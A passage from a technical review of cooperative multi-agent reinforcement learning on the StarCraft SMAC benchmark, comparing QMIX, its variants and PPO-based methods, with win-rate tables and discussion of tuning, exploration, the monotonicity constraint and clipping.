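Researchers still use the difficulty labels, but they don't always give a map the same one. *QSIM* (2026), which proposes a change to how QMIX and similar methods compute their training targets, lists 3s5z and 10m_vs_11m as hard. That is reasonable for 10m_vs_11m, where standard QMIX reached only 76% in its tests after 2 million steps, compared with 97% in 2019. QMIX also did worse than in 2019 on MMM2 (38% against 69%) and better on 2c_vs_64zg (84% against 58%). Game version, settings and training time could each explain such differences, and any of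 them would move a map from one class to another.

Tuned versions of QMIX have won most of their games on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and corridor since 2021, but *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) still describes both maps as unsolved by the leading methods, including QMIX.

### The room left at the top, and the exploration conjecture

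In December 2019, the best algorithm, QMIX, won 1% of its games on the map corridor, 2% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 3% on 6h_vs_8z. These three maps account for about 60% of the gap between QMIX's average win rate and a perfect score.

A map is useless for ranking algorithms if they all score near zero or all score near 100%. The 2019 ranking therefore depended on the maps with scores in between, and the three hardest maps were useful mainly as targets for later methods.

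Rashid and colleagues suspected that exploration was the bottleneck on many of the Super Hard maps, but the 2019 experiments did not test this. The hypothesis was plausible because each agent explored by taking random actions independently of its teammates, and the share of random actions fell to 5% within the first 50,000 steps. On corridor, where a game can last 400 steps, that is as few as 125 games. Six zealots moving at random will hardly ever line up across the choke point and stay there long enough to learn that it works.

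*MAVEN* (2019), by Anuj Mahajan and three of SMAC's designers, proposed a different way of exploring. At the start of each game, a learned policy picks a value that all agents share until the game ends, and each agent's choices depend on it. The team therefore plays in one joint style for the whole game, and an extra term in the training objective encourages different values to produce distinct styles. MAVEN did substantially better than QMIX on corridor and 6h_vs_8z, and about as well on the easier maps.

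That result fits the conjecture but does not isolate the effect of exploration, because the shared value also lets the team represent action values that QMIX alone cannot. Mahajan and colleagues also thought SMAC a poor test of exploration, since the units start fighting almost as soon as they appear, so they built extra maps to test it. In one, two marines can reach an enemy zealot through a short or a long corridor, and the short one closes halfway through training. The agents trained with MAVEN switched to the long corridor, while those trained with QMIX never recovered.

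A cleaner test followed in *Weighted QMIX* (2020), by Rashid and three others. They kept the game version and QMIX setup of 2019 and stretched the decline in random actions from 50,000 steps to 1 million. They also tried their new method, which gives less weight to errors on joint actions that look inferior, so that the monotonicity constraint does less harm to the estimate for the best one. The three hardest maps behaved differently:

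- On corridor, QMIX won games only with the longer exploration. Weighted QMIX won none at first, and improved markedly after a change to its network.
- On 6h_vs_8z, longer exploration was necessary but not sufficient, as only Weighted QMIX turned it into a good policy.
- On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, longer exploration helped no method, and QMIX came close to solving the map anyway.

The conjecture holds up for two of the three maps. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, Rashid and colleagues concluded that neither exploration nor the monotonicity constraint was the limiting factor. The setup was otherwise the same as in 2019, so the earlier 2% was probably due more to shorter training than to QMIX being unable to play the map.

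The same paper also describes QMIX as brittle when agents explore a lot, because it must then fit the values of many bad joint actions at once. With the longer schedule, both versions of Weighted QMIX clearly beat QMIX on 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m.

### Why QMIX won and COMA lost

Rashid and colleagues tested two possible explanations for QMIX's lead over VDN. QMIX's mixing network uses the full game state, and it can combine the agents' values nonlinearly, in ways that no weighted sum can match. They removed or changed parts of the algorithm on 3s5z, 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2, which they chose because the gap between QMIX and VDN was large there.

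The game state mattered a great deal. Adding a state-dependent term to VDN's sum improved VDN, though not to QMIX's level. The nonlinearity in QMIX's mixing network mattered much less. The researchers plotted the functions that the trained mixing networks computed and found them close to weighted sums at almost every step. On 2c_vs_64zg, a visible curve appeared only near the end of the game. A version of QMIX trained with a two-layer mixing network and no nonlinearity did about as well as the original, except on 2c_vs_64zg, where it did slightly worse.

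A version with a single linear layer did about as well on 3s5z but worse on the other two maps. One linear layer can represent the same functions as two, but it learns more slowly. On a small artificial task with random data, the two-layer version reduced its error faster.

QMIX beat VDN in the two-step game described earlier because it could represent rewards that no sum can fit. On these SMAC maps, it won mostly because it used the game state and was easier to train. Its 2019 lead is therefore weak evidence that the more flexible team value Rashid and colleagues designed it to represent helps on these maps.

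The explanation for COMA's poor results has less evidence behind it. Rashid and colleagues took them to show that methods which learn values from stored games need less experience than methods which adjust policies using only fresh games. The training settings do favour learning from stored games. After each game, QMIX trained on 32 games sampled from the latest 5,000, so it used each game about 32 times on average. COMA updated its policies once after every eight games, then discarded them.

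The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation by giving COMA a value network much like QMIX's. This changed little on the two maps they tried, and adding the game state made COMA worse on 2s3z. But one algorithm can't represent every method that adjusts policies using fresh games, and the researchers left the cause of the gap to future research. PPO, another such method, later reached scores similar to QMIX's.

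QTRAN, a method that drops the monotonicity constraint, barely beat IQL on relatively easy maps, so *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* tested it on only three maps and left it out of the full comparison.

### With and without memory

All the learning agents in the main experiment had recurrent policies. To test whether the agents needed memory, Rashid and colleagues retrained QMIX with agent networks that used only the current observation and compared the two versions on two maps.

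The agents did not need memory on 3s5z, but it was crucial for learning to kite on 3s_vs_5z, probably because a stalker cannot observe its own weapon's cooldown.

This was a real test of memory, but it covered only two of the 14 maps, too few to show how common either result is. Researchers have since tested memory on more of them. It also matters what an agent needs to remember. A stalker that keeps track of its own weapon is making up for missing information about itself, which is a different problem from working out what a teammate has seen.

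## Tuned QMIX reaches 90% or more on 15 maps

After the first SMAC results, several groups published variants of QMIX that loosen its monotonicity constraint, each reporting that its variant beat QMIX. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that two of the variants, QPLEX and DOP, beat QMIX in the papers that introduced them but lost to it in another group's tests.

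The algorithms also differed in more than the constraint. QPLEX's mixing network had 476,000 parameters, compared with 41,000 for QMIX's. LICA, which drops the constraint altogether, had a central network of almost 30 million parameters, and its developers trained it on 64 million environment steps. Hu and colleagues call such details code-level optimizations, meaning implementation choices that the experimental design ignores but that may change the result. They tuned these choices and left QMIX's algorithm largely unchanged. Their experiments used version 4.10 of StarCraft II, with five runs per result and 10 million environment steps per run.

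### What each change did

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the network's weights. QMIX had used RMSProp, which scales each change by the recent size of the gradients. Adam does this and also averages recent gradients, so the weights keep moving in a consistent direction. With eight games running in parallel, replacing RMSProp with Adam raised QMIX's win rate on corridor from 0% to 100%. Hu and colleagues think Adam helps the networks keep up with the rapid supply of new games.

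Running games in parallel saves time, but QMIX did better with fewer parallel games for the same number of steps. If a game lasts 50 steps, ten million steps make 200,000 games. Playing eight at a time gives 25,000 rounds of play and training, while playing four gives 50,000. Hu and colleagues still used eight, which let them finish a run within nine hours on one graphics card.

They also changed the training target, which in ordinary QMIX counts only one step's reward before it relies on an estimate. Early in training this estimate is poor, and each update passes information about a reward back by only one step. A longer target adds up the actual rewards of $n$ steps before it relies on the estimate:

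$$G_t^{(n)} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n \max_{\mathbf{u}} Q_{tot}(s_{t+n}, \mathbf{u})$$

Peng's Q(λ), a method from 1994, averages the targets of all lengths:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1}\,G_t^{(n)}$$

With λ = 0 this is the usual one-step target, and as λ approaches 1 it becomes the sum of all rewards until the end of the game. With λ = 0.6, the one-step target gets 40% of the weight, the two-step target 24% and the three-step target 14%. QMIX learned faster with moderate values of λ but did worse at 0.9, where the average target is ten steps long, compared with two and a half at 0.6. Longer sums of rewards vary more from game to game. Because the rewards come from stored games, longer sums also depend on more actions that the agents would no longer choose.

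Storing too many old games causes similar trouble. QMIX learned less stably with a store of 20,000 games than with 5,000. The number was already 5,000 in 2019, so this is a reason to avoid larger stores rather than an improvement. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) later published a reworked version of the paper under the same title in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, adding that a smaller store hurt as well.

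Widening QMIX's networks from 64 to 256 units per layer raised the win rate on 3s5z_vs_3s6z by 18 points. Most of the benefit came from widening the agents' recurrent networks, and a wider mixing network helped little. This fits the earlier finding that the mixing functions QMIX learns on SMAC are nearly weighted sums. Hu and Wang's group suspects that the agents needed more room to represent past observations, but a wider network also has more capacity for processing the current observation, so the experiment does not show that the map requires memory.

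The last change was to reduce random exploration more slowly. Decreasing the rate of random actions over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised the win rate by 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and by 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Training collapsed when the decrease took 1 million steps. *Weighted QMIX* had found no benefit from a 1-million-step decrease on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, possibly because it was too long.

In 2020, Rashid and colleagues called for exploration methods that go beyond individual random actions, and recommended testing them on the Super Hard maps. Hu and colleagues passed 90% on all five of those maps with individual random actions. Their results also weaken the case that corridor requires long exploration. In the general setting described below, the rate of random actions declines over only 100,000 steps, and QMIX still wins every test game on corridor. Under the 2019 settings, a longer schedule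 was enough to make QMIX win on that map, but other changes can also make it win.

### Scores before and after tuning

The table gives the best median win rates in percent. Besides the 14 maps of 2019 it includes 8m_vs_9m.

| Class | Map | QMIX before tuning | QMIX tuned for each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2s_vs_1sc | 100 | 100 |
| | 2s3z | 100 | 100 |
| | 1c3s5z | 100 | 100 |
| | 3s5z | 100 | 100 |
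| | 10m_vs_11m | 98 | 100 |
| Hard | 8m_vs_9m | 84 | 100 |
| | 5m_vs_6m | 84 | 90 |
| | 3s_vs_5z | 96 | 100 |
| | bane_vs_bane | 100 | 100 |
| | 2c_vs_64zg | 100 | 100 |
| Super Hard | corridor | 0 | 100 |
| | MMM2 | 98 | 100 |
| | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 | 93 |
| | 27m_vs_30m | 56 | 100 |
| | 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 93 |
| | **Average** | **75** | **98** |

Four maps account for over 90% of the total gain: corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 27m_vs_30m. The improvement on 5m_vs_6m is about two games out of 32.

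The results in the "before" column come from a different setup than the 2019 experiment. QMIX already trained on batches of 128 stored games instead of 32, and it played on a newer version of StarCraft II. These differences may explain why it did so much better on MMM2 than in 2019.

Hu and colleagues searched for the best settings separately on each map. Their options were two optimizers, two learning rates, three batch sizes, three replay buffer sizes, four values of λ and four exploration schedules, which makes 576 combinations. The score on 3s5z_vs_3s6z comes from the wider network, and the one on 6h_vs_8z from λ = 0.3. The right-hand column therefore shows QMIX's results after tuning for each map, and no single configuration produced all of them. With so many combinations, the best score on a map may also be partly due to luck.

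### One general setting, and QMIX against its variants

To compare algorithms more fairly, Hu and colleagues looked for one setting per algorithm that works across maps. They searched on only two maps, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, then tested the settings on nine Hard and Super Hard maps. For QMIX they chose Adam, batches of 128 games, λ = 0.6 and networks of the original width. They made an exception for 6h_vs_8z, which kept its slower exploration schedule of 500,000 steps.

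Among the variants, Qatten computes the mixing weights with an attention mechanism, so the state determines how much each agent counts. Its constraint is about as strict as QMIX's. QPLEX applies the constraint only to advantages, the differences between an action's value and the value of the best action. In the table below, the first column of scores repeats the map-by-map results, and the other score columns use the general settings.

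| Map | QMIX, tuned for each map | QMIX | VDN | Qatten | QPLEX | Weighted QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 93 | 75 | 43 | 62 | 68 | 56 |
| corridor | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 93 | 84 | 87 | 82 | 78 | 75 |
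| MMM2 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Average** | **97** | **94** | **90** | **93** | **92** | **90** |

Without map-by-map tuning, seven of QMIX's nine scores stay the same. The other two fall, from 93% to 75% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and from 93% to 84% on 6h_vs_8z. The 18-point drop on 3s5z_vs_3s6z equals the gain from the wider network.

Hu and colleagues conclude that QMIX outperforms its variants. Their results undermine the published claims that the variants are better, but are weak evidence that QMIX is the best of the five algorithms. On seven of the nine maps, all five score within five points of each other. QMIX leads VDN by a total of 35 points across the nine maps, but 32 of those come from 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and VDN is slightly ahead on 6h_vs_8z.

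The tuning was not perfectly equal either. Hu and colleagues ran VDN and Weighted QMIX with QMIX's settings and cut QPLEX's mixing network to about a third of its original size. They defend the shared settings by reporting that the best values were similar for all these algorithms.

They also see a trend of lower scores with weaker constraints, from QMIX through QPLEX and Weighted QMIX to LICA, which did far worse than the rest. But VDN, which they rank as having the strictest constraint, scored below both QMIX and QPLEX. LICA adjusts policies directly instead of learning action values for each agent, so its poor results could have other causes.

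Tuning improved QMIX by 100 points on corridor, where the five algorithms differ by at most four points under comparable settings. Researchers who tune their own method but run QMIX with old settings can therefore report a large improvement that has nothing to do with their idea. A win over QMIX on SMAC means little unless QMIX received the same search, the same number of steps and the same number of parallel games. When all five algorithms receive the same treatment, most of the nine maps can't be used to rank them, and on four maps they tie exactly.

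Ellis, Cook and colleagues used a copy of the tuned code as their QMIX implementation in *SMACv2*. But weaker versions of QMIX remain in use, including the one tested in *QSIM*, which was trained for far fewer steps.

### A game that QMIX cannot represent

If loosening the constraint does not help on SMAC, the reason may be that the constraint does little harm there. It is certainly harmful in other games. Hu and colleagues give an example with two agents, who each choose A, B or C once and then receive a shared reward:

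| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If agent 2 plays A, agent 1 does better with A than with B, because 12 is more than −12. If agent 2 plays B, agent 1 does better with B. QMIX would have to give A the higher value in the first case and B the higher value in the second. It can't, because the monotonicity constraint limits each agent to one ranking of its own actions, whatever the other agent does.

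In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, QMIX estimated the reward for (A, A) at −12 and preferred B and C. The expected rewards show why learning tends to go this way. Suppose agent 2 plays A with probability $p$. Then A earns agent 1 an average of $12p - 12(1-p) = 24p - 12$, while B or C earns $-12p$. So A is better only if $p$ is above 1/3, the probability with which a random partner plays A. If one agent plays A even slightly less often than that, the other does better by playing B or C.

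QMIX could have chosen the right actions despite the constraint. A monotonic network can assign 12 to (A, A) and −6 to every other pair. If all nine pairs are equally common in the data, this estimate has a total squared error of 288, while the best estimate that favours B or C for both agents has an error of about 461. But agents that already prefer B or C almost never play A together, so the pair with the highest reward hardly affects the error during training.

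Hu and colleagues got QMIX to solve the game by changing the four penalties from −12 to −0.5, which doesn't change the best choice. Agent 1 then does better with A if its partner plays A more than about 4% of the time. QMIX learned 12 for (A, A) and −0.3 for every other pair. Those estimates are still inexact, but they lead to the right actions.

### Does SMAC's reward suit monotonic mixing?

Hu and colleagues argue that SMAC is unlike this game because its reward can be divided fairly among the agents. Each agent can get credit for the damage it deals, the agents near a dying enemy can share the reward for the kill, and all the agents can share the victory bonus. The team's return is then the sum of the individual returns. They think this explains why QMIX works on SMAC and why even VDN, which simply adds up the agents' values, does well.

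The argument has a gap, as an example of overkill shows. Suppose two marines are shooting at two enemies. Enemy X has 6 hit points left and will die from one more shot, while enemy Y has full health. Before scaling, the reward for the next volley is 22 (12 for damage and 10 for the kill) if the marines choose different targets. It is 16 if both shoot at X, since the second shot is wasted, and 12 if both shoot at Y. Each marine should therefore shoot at the enemy its partner does not. Because its better target depends on its partner's choice, as in the matrix game, no monotonic network can represent these four rewards exactly.

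Splitting the reward fairly doesn't remove the problem because each marine's share still depends on what the other does. VDN and QMIX need an estimate for each agent that depends only on that agent's own history and action.

But this kind of violation is fairly harmless, because a monotonic network can still give the highest value to "marine 1 shoots at X, marine 2 at Y" and misjudge only the pairs of actions that the team does not choose. Learning also tends to lead the marines to split their fire. If one marine always shoots at X, the other earns more by switching to Y, whereas in the matrix game an agent whose partner avoids A does best by avoiding it too. Monotonic mixing may therefore work well enough in SMAC fights, even though the reward does not guarantee it.

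The paper also gives a short, informal proof that a monotonic mixing network can represent every purely cooperative task. Hu and colleagues define such a task as one where raising some agents' values raises the team's value, and where no agent's value rises at another's expense. This definition is about the agents' value estimates, which depend on how the algorithm divides up the team's value. It also excludes nearly all the cases in which the monotonicity constraint would fail. The proof therefore can't establish that SMAC is purely cooperative, and Hu and colleagues rely on the argument about fair shares for that.

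A further claim is that the constraint speeds up learning. Keeping a mixing weight non-negative halves its range, so with $N$ weights the search space shrinks by a factor of $2^N$. This count exaggerates the benefit because much of the excluded space repeats functions that are still in the smaller space. Flipping the signs of an agent's value and of all the weights attached to it leaves the team's value unchanged. ICLR Blogposts also concedes that the best solution may lie outside the smaller space.

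The experiments are more convincing than the count. Hu and colleagues built RIIT, an algorithm with separate policy networks that uses a QMIX-style mixing network only to evaluate them. RIIT's agents do not choose actions by comparing values, so the algorithm works with or without the constraint. It learned markedly better with it, on SMAC maps and in a predator-prey game where agents chase a moving target. VMIX, an earlier algorithm that also trains policies directly, learned faster on SMAC with the constraint. Unlike the comparison between QMIX and its variants, these tests change one thing at a time. They do not show how QMIX itself performs without the constraint.

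### QMIX without the constraint

*Beyond Monotonicity* (2025), by a different group (Tianmeng Hu, Cui and colleagues), reports the opposite result for QMIX. They allowed negative mixing weights and compared this unconstrained version with QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on 3s_vs_5z, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Over five runs of 10 million steps, it learned faster and reached higher win rates than QMIX. In the matrix game above, it learned all nine rewards correctly and chose A for both agents.

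They had expected it to do only about as well as QMIX on SMAC. They explain the result by arguing that nearly greedy play corrects mistakes. An unconstrained network can fit every reward even when the agents' individually preferred actions do not form the best joint action. Tianmeng Hu and colleagues prove that such solutions are unstable when agents mostly choose the actions they currently prefer, so continued exploration drives training away from these solutions. The proof covers games with a single state, like the matrix game, but not battles with many steps.

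The SMAC comparison does not isolate the constraint, because the new version differs from QMIX in two other ways:

- Its training target uses the actions that the agents actually took next instead of the best available ones. Without the constraint, picking each agent's favourite action no longer reliably finds the best joint action.
- The agents receive an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. One network learns to predict the output of another, fixed network, and its error is large in states that the team has rarely visited. The error serves as the bonus.

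Tianmeng Hu and colleagues attribute QMIX's difficulties on these maps to its "inherent structural constraints". That can't be the main obstacle, since the 2021 paper had already reported win rates of 100%, 100% and 93% on the same three maps with the constraint in place. The two groups also disagree about exploration. *Beyond Monotonicity* reports that more random actions gave QMIX no benefit in preliminary experiments, whereas the 2021 paper reported gains of 23 and 38 points from reducing random actions more slowly. Testing tuned QMIX with the same bonus and the same kind of target, with and without negative weights, would be more informative than either comparison.

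More recent work supports the view that monotonic mixing rarely hurts performance on SMAC. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as "nearly monotonic". Its analysis of where training converges in matrix games shows that loosening the monotonicity constraint does not ensure a good result. QPLEX can settle on inferior joint actions, and in some games Weighted QMIX cannot settle on the best one, whatever its weights. The paper therefore tests its own method on strongly non-monotonic matrix games and predator-prey tasks as well as on SMAC. Researchers need such non-monotonic tasks to show that a method overcomes QMIX's constraint, because a well-tuned QMIX leaves little room for improvement on SMAC.

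## Independent and centralised PPO reach similar scores

COMA's 18% average in 2019 suggested that methods which learn only from fresh games needed too much experience to do well on SMAC. By 2021 another such method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), was scoring about as high as QMIX. One version of PPO did so without using the global state, which raised the question of whether SMAC needs centralised training.

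### PPO's clipped objective

PPO comes from research on single agents. A simple policy-gradient method plays some games, updates the policy once and discards the data, because repeated updates on the same data often change the policy so much that it gets worse. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to make several updates from each batch of data.

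PPO trains two networks. The policy network gives each action a probability, and the critic estimates $V$, the expected return from the present situation. After each step, the program computes how much better things went than the critic expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Suppose the critic estimates a return of 10, and the agent then receives a reward of 0.23 and reaches a situation with an estimated return of 12. Then $\delta_t$ is 0.23 + 0.99 × 12 − 10 = 2.11. The advantage estimate $\hat A_t$ adds the differences from later steps, multiplying the weight by $\gamma\lambda$ at each step. PPO thus compares an action with the current policy's average return, whereas QPLEX compares it with the best action.

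The policy network then maximises

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(u_t \mid \tau_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u_t \mid \tau_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the games. Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer end of that range. A common choice for $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

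In a simple example, a marine can only attack or retreat, and a single parameter $\theta$ sets its probability of attacking to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The old policy attacked with probability 0.40, and the advantage estimate for attacking was 2. Each update adds 0.1 times the slope of the objective to $\theta$.

| Updates made | Probability of attacking | Ratio | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
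| 1 | 0.429 | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.459 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 1.23 | 0 |

Once the ratio passes 1.2, the objective stays at 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 however likely the attack becomes, so the slope is zero and this example stops raising the marine's probability of attacking. Without clipping, that probability would keep rising for as long as the program trained on the same batch.

The minimum in the formula lets training correct mistakes. If the advantage is −2 and an update has raised the ratio to 1.5, the unclipped term is −3 and the clipped term is −2.4. The objective uses the lower value, −3, which still varies with the ratio, so training pushes the action's probability back down.

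Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio past the limit, but an update can still overshoot it, as the third one in the table does. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) reports that some ratios measured on the SMAC map 2s3z exceeded 1.2 with $\epsilon$ = 0.1, which sets the upper limit at 1.1.

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon$ = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. The second average was negative because the policy became much worse than random on one task.

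### Independent PPO on 16 maps

Independent PPO (IPPO) and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) are two ways to train a SMAC team, and they differ in the critic's input. IPPO's critic receives only the agent's own observations, while MAPPO's also receives global information. Both methods use the critic only during training, and their policies act on local observations, so both allow decentralised play.

*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested independent PPO (IPPO) on 16 maps. Three of the researchers had also helped design SMAC. All agents shared one policy network and one critic network, and each agent was trained on the team's reward. On most maps, the networks received the agent's last four observations instead of using recurrent memory.

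IPPO clearly beat QMIX on three of the Super Hard maps, in a comparison that predates the tuned version of QMIX. After 10 million steps, IPPO won 80% of its games on corridor, 60% on 6h_vs_8z and 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. It also did better than QMIX on the easy maps 3m and 2m_vs_1z, though QMIX had better results overall.

The full version of IPPO clips changes to both the policy and the critic's estimates. An experiment on six maps tested whether this clipping explains why IPPO did so much better than earlier independent learners. With both kinds of clipping removed, the agents did poorly on all six maps. Clipping the policy was essential, while clipping the critic helped only on some maps, including corridor and MMM2.

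Clipping also slows the policy's changes, so smaller steps alone might have given the same benefit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested this by lowering the learning rate of the unclipped version, but it still performed worse than IPPO. A lower learning rate shrinks every update equally, while clipping mostly affects updates that would change an action's probability by a lot.

### Why independent learning did not fail

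Independent learners face two well-known problems. Their teammates' behaviour keeps changing, so their experience goes out of date. They may also settle on a safe but inferior joint action because the best one earns a low reward if only one agent tries it. This second problem is called relative overgeneralisation, and the matrix game with the reward of 12 is an example.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues think clipping reduces the first problem by suppressing updates that would be catastrophic for performance. If no agent changes its behaviour abruptly, what the others have learned about it stays roughly valid. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) point to another difference from independent Q-learning (IQL). IQL learns from stored games in which teammates follow old policies, while IPPO learns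 only from games played with the agents' current policies. This is not enough on its own to explain IPPO's scores, since COMA also learns from games played with current policies.

Sun and colleagues later gave the clipping explanation a theoretical basis. They proved a lower bound on how much the agents improve in one round of training, and this bound falls as the total change in the agents' policies grows. If clipping keeps each agent's change below $\epsilon$, the total is at most $N\epsilon$ for $N$ agents. With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, that limit is 1.0 for five agents and 5.4 for 27, so a team of 27 would need an $\epsilon$ of about 0.04 to have the same limit as a team of five. In their experiments, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 gave the highest returns on four maps, and training with 0.5 or 1.0 soon stalled, especially on 10m_vs_11m and 27m_vs_30m.

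The proof applies to a simpler model than SMAC, one where the agents' local states together make up the full state. The predicted link with team size doesn't always appear in practice either. In the best MAPPO settings another group found, $\epsilon$ is 0.05 with five marines on 5m_vs_6m and 0.2 with 27 marines on 27m_vs_30m. Training also makes five passes over each batch on the larger map and ten on the smaller one, so the policies have less opportunity to change on the larger map.

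Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that the SMAC maps where IPPO succeeds do not have the problem of relative overgeneralisation. To check that IPPO is vulnerable to this problem, they ran it on Stag Hunt, a task that penalises agents for trying to catch their prey alone, and IPPO did fail there. This makes their conclusion about SMAC much more convincing than the win rates alone would, because it rules out the possibility that IPPO is immune.

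One suggested reason for the similar scores is that a battle has many steps, so agents can turn a difficult simultaneous decision into a series of easier ones. For example, if two marines waste a shot on the same dying enemy, both can see half a second later that it is dead and choose again. In the matrix game, a single failure to coordinate brings a penalty of 12 and ends the game.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also call the value of SMAC's global state unclear, which was a fair description of the evidence in 2020. They go too far in asking whether relative overgeneralisation matters in practice at all, since one benchmark without the problem is little evidence of how common it is in other tasks.

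### MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX on 23 maps

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021, revised 2022) reports a larger comparison on all 23 maps, with six runs per map and up to 10 million steps per run. It takes the median of the last ten tests in each run, then the median of those six results. This is stricter than the 2019 procedure, which used the best test from late in training.

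The table gives win rates in percent for the eight launch maps where MAPPO scored below 100 or where the training budget mattered a lot. The last two columns come from shorter training.

| Map | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX | MAPPO, fewer steps | IPPO, fewer steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 96.9 | 96.9 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 96.9 | 93.0 | 95.3 | 81.2 | 87.5 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 87.5 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 64.1 |
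| MMM2 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 51.6 | 26.6 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 75.0 | 65.6 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 | 93.8 | 73.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| corridor | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 | 93.8 | 89.1 |

With full training, MAPPO averages about 96% on the 14 launch maps, IPPO 93% and QMIX 82%. MAPPO and IPPO differ by less than four points, or little more than one game in 32, on 13 of the 14 maps. The other map, 27m_vs_30m, accounts for more than half of the difference between their averages.

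QMIX's lower average comes mostly from two maps, 6h_vs_8z and 27m_vs_30m. Yu and colleagues tuned QMIX, but they kept batches of 32 games and reduced random exploration within the first 50,000 steps. With larger batches and settings tuned for each map, QMIX averages about 98% on the same 14 maps. PPO therefore caught up with QMIX, but these results do not show that PPO is the better algorithm.

For some of the medians, the individual runs differed widely. MAPPO's win rate on 3s5z_vs_3s6z has a standard deviation of 34 points, about what five runs at 84% and one at zero would produce. IPPO's standard deviation on 6h_vs_8z is almost as large. Yu and colleagues extended training on 3s5z_vs_3s6z to 40 million steps because MAPPO was still improving after 10 million.

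*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* describes its tuning as minimal, but its settings were chosen separately for each map. Each round of training collects 400 steps from each of eight parallel games, so 10 million steps allow only about 3,100 rounds. MAPPO trains on each batch for 5, 10 or 15 passes, depending on the map. Fifteen passes led to poor policies on MMM2 and corridor, and dividing the batch into four parts made MAPPO fail on every map in that test. Large values of the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ also reduced performance. These results are consistent with the idea that agents learn badly when their teammates change too much at once.

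### How much the training budget changes

The shorter runs used the same number of steps on each map as the experiments with RODE, a method that learns roles for the agents. On MMM2, MAPPO's win rate was 51.6% in the shorter runs, compared with 90.6% in the longer ones, and IPPO's was 26.6%, compared with 86.7%.

With the same smaller budget, QMIX reached 82.8% on MMM2, 31 points ahead of MAPPO. With longer training, it fell three points behind. On corridor, MAPPO did better with the smaller budget, reaching 93.8% against 64.1% for QMIX. Methods that use fresh games therefore do not always need more experience on SMAC, although they do on MMM2.

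The ranking of MAPPO and IPPO can also change with longer training. On 3s5z, IPPO leads by 12 points after the shorter training period, but the two tie after the longer one. On 10m_vs_11m, IPPO leads by six points after the shorter period, and MAPPO leads by four after the longer one.

RODE averages about 90% on the 14 maps, compared with 86% for MAPPO after equally long training and 96% after full training. With equal training, MAPPO still did as well as RODE or better on 10 of the 14 maps, as Yu and colleagues report. Its average was lower mostly because it scored far below RODE on MMM2, 3s5z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

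Researchers disagree about what counts as an equal training budget. Yu and colleagues gave PPO and QMIX the same number of environment steps. Papoudakis and colleagues gave on-policy methods, which learn only from fresh games, 40 million steps and off-policy methods 4 million. They argued that on-policy methods learn less from each game but are not generally slower to train if the simulator is fast. Both choices are defensible, because it makes sense to limit steps when games are slow to run and computing time when they are fast. A win rate on a map like MMM2 means little unless the number of training steps is also reported.

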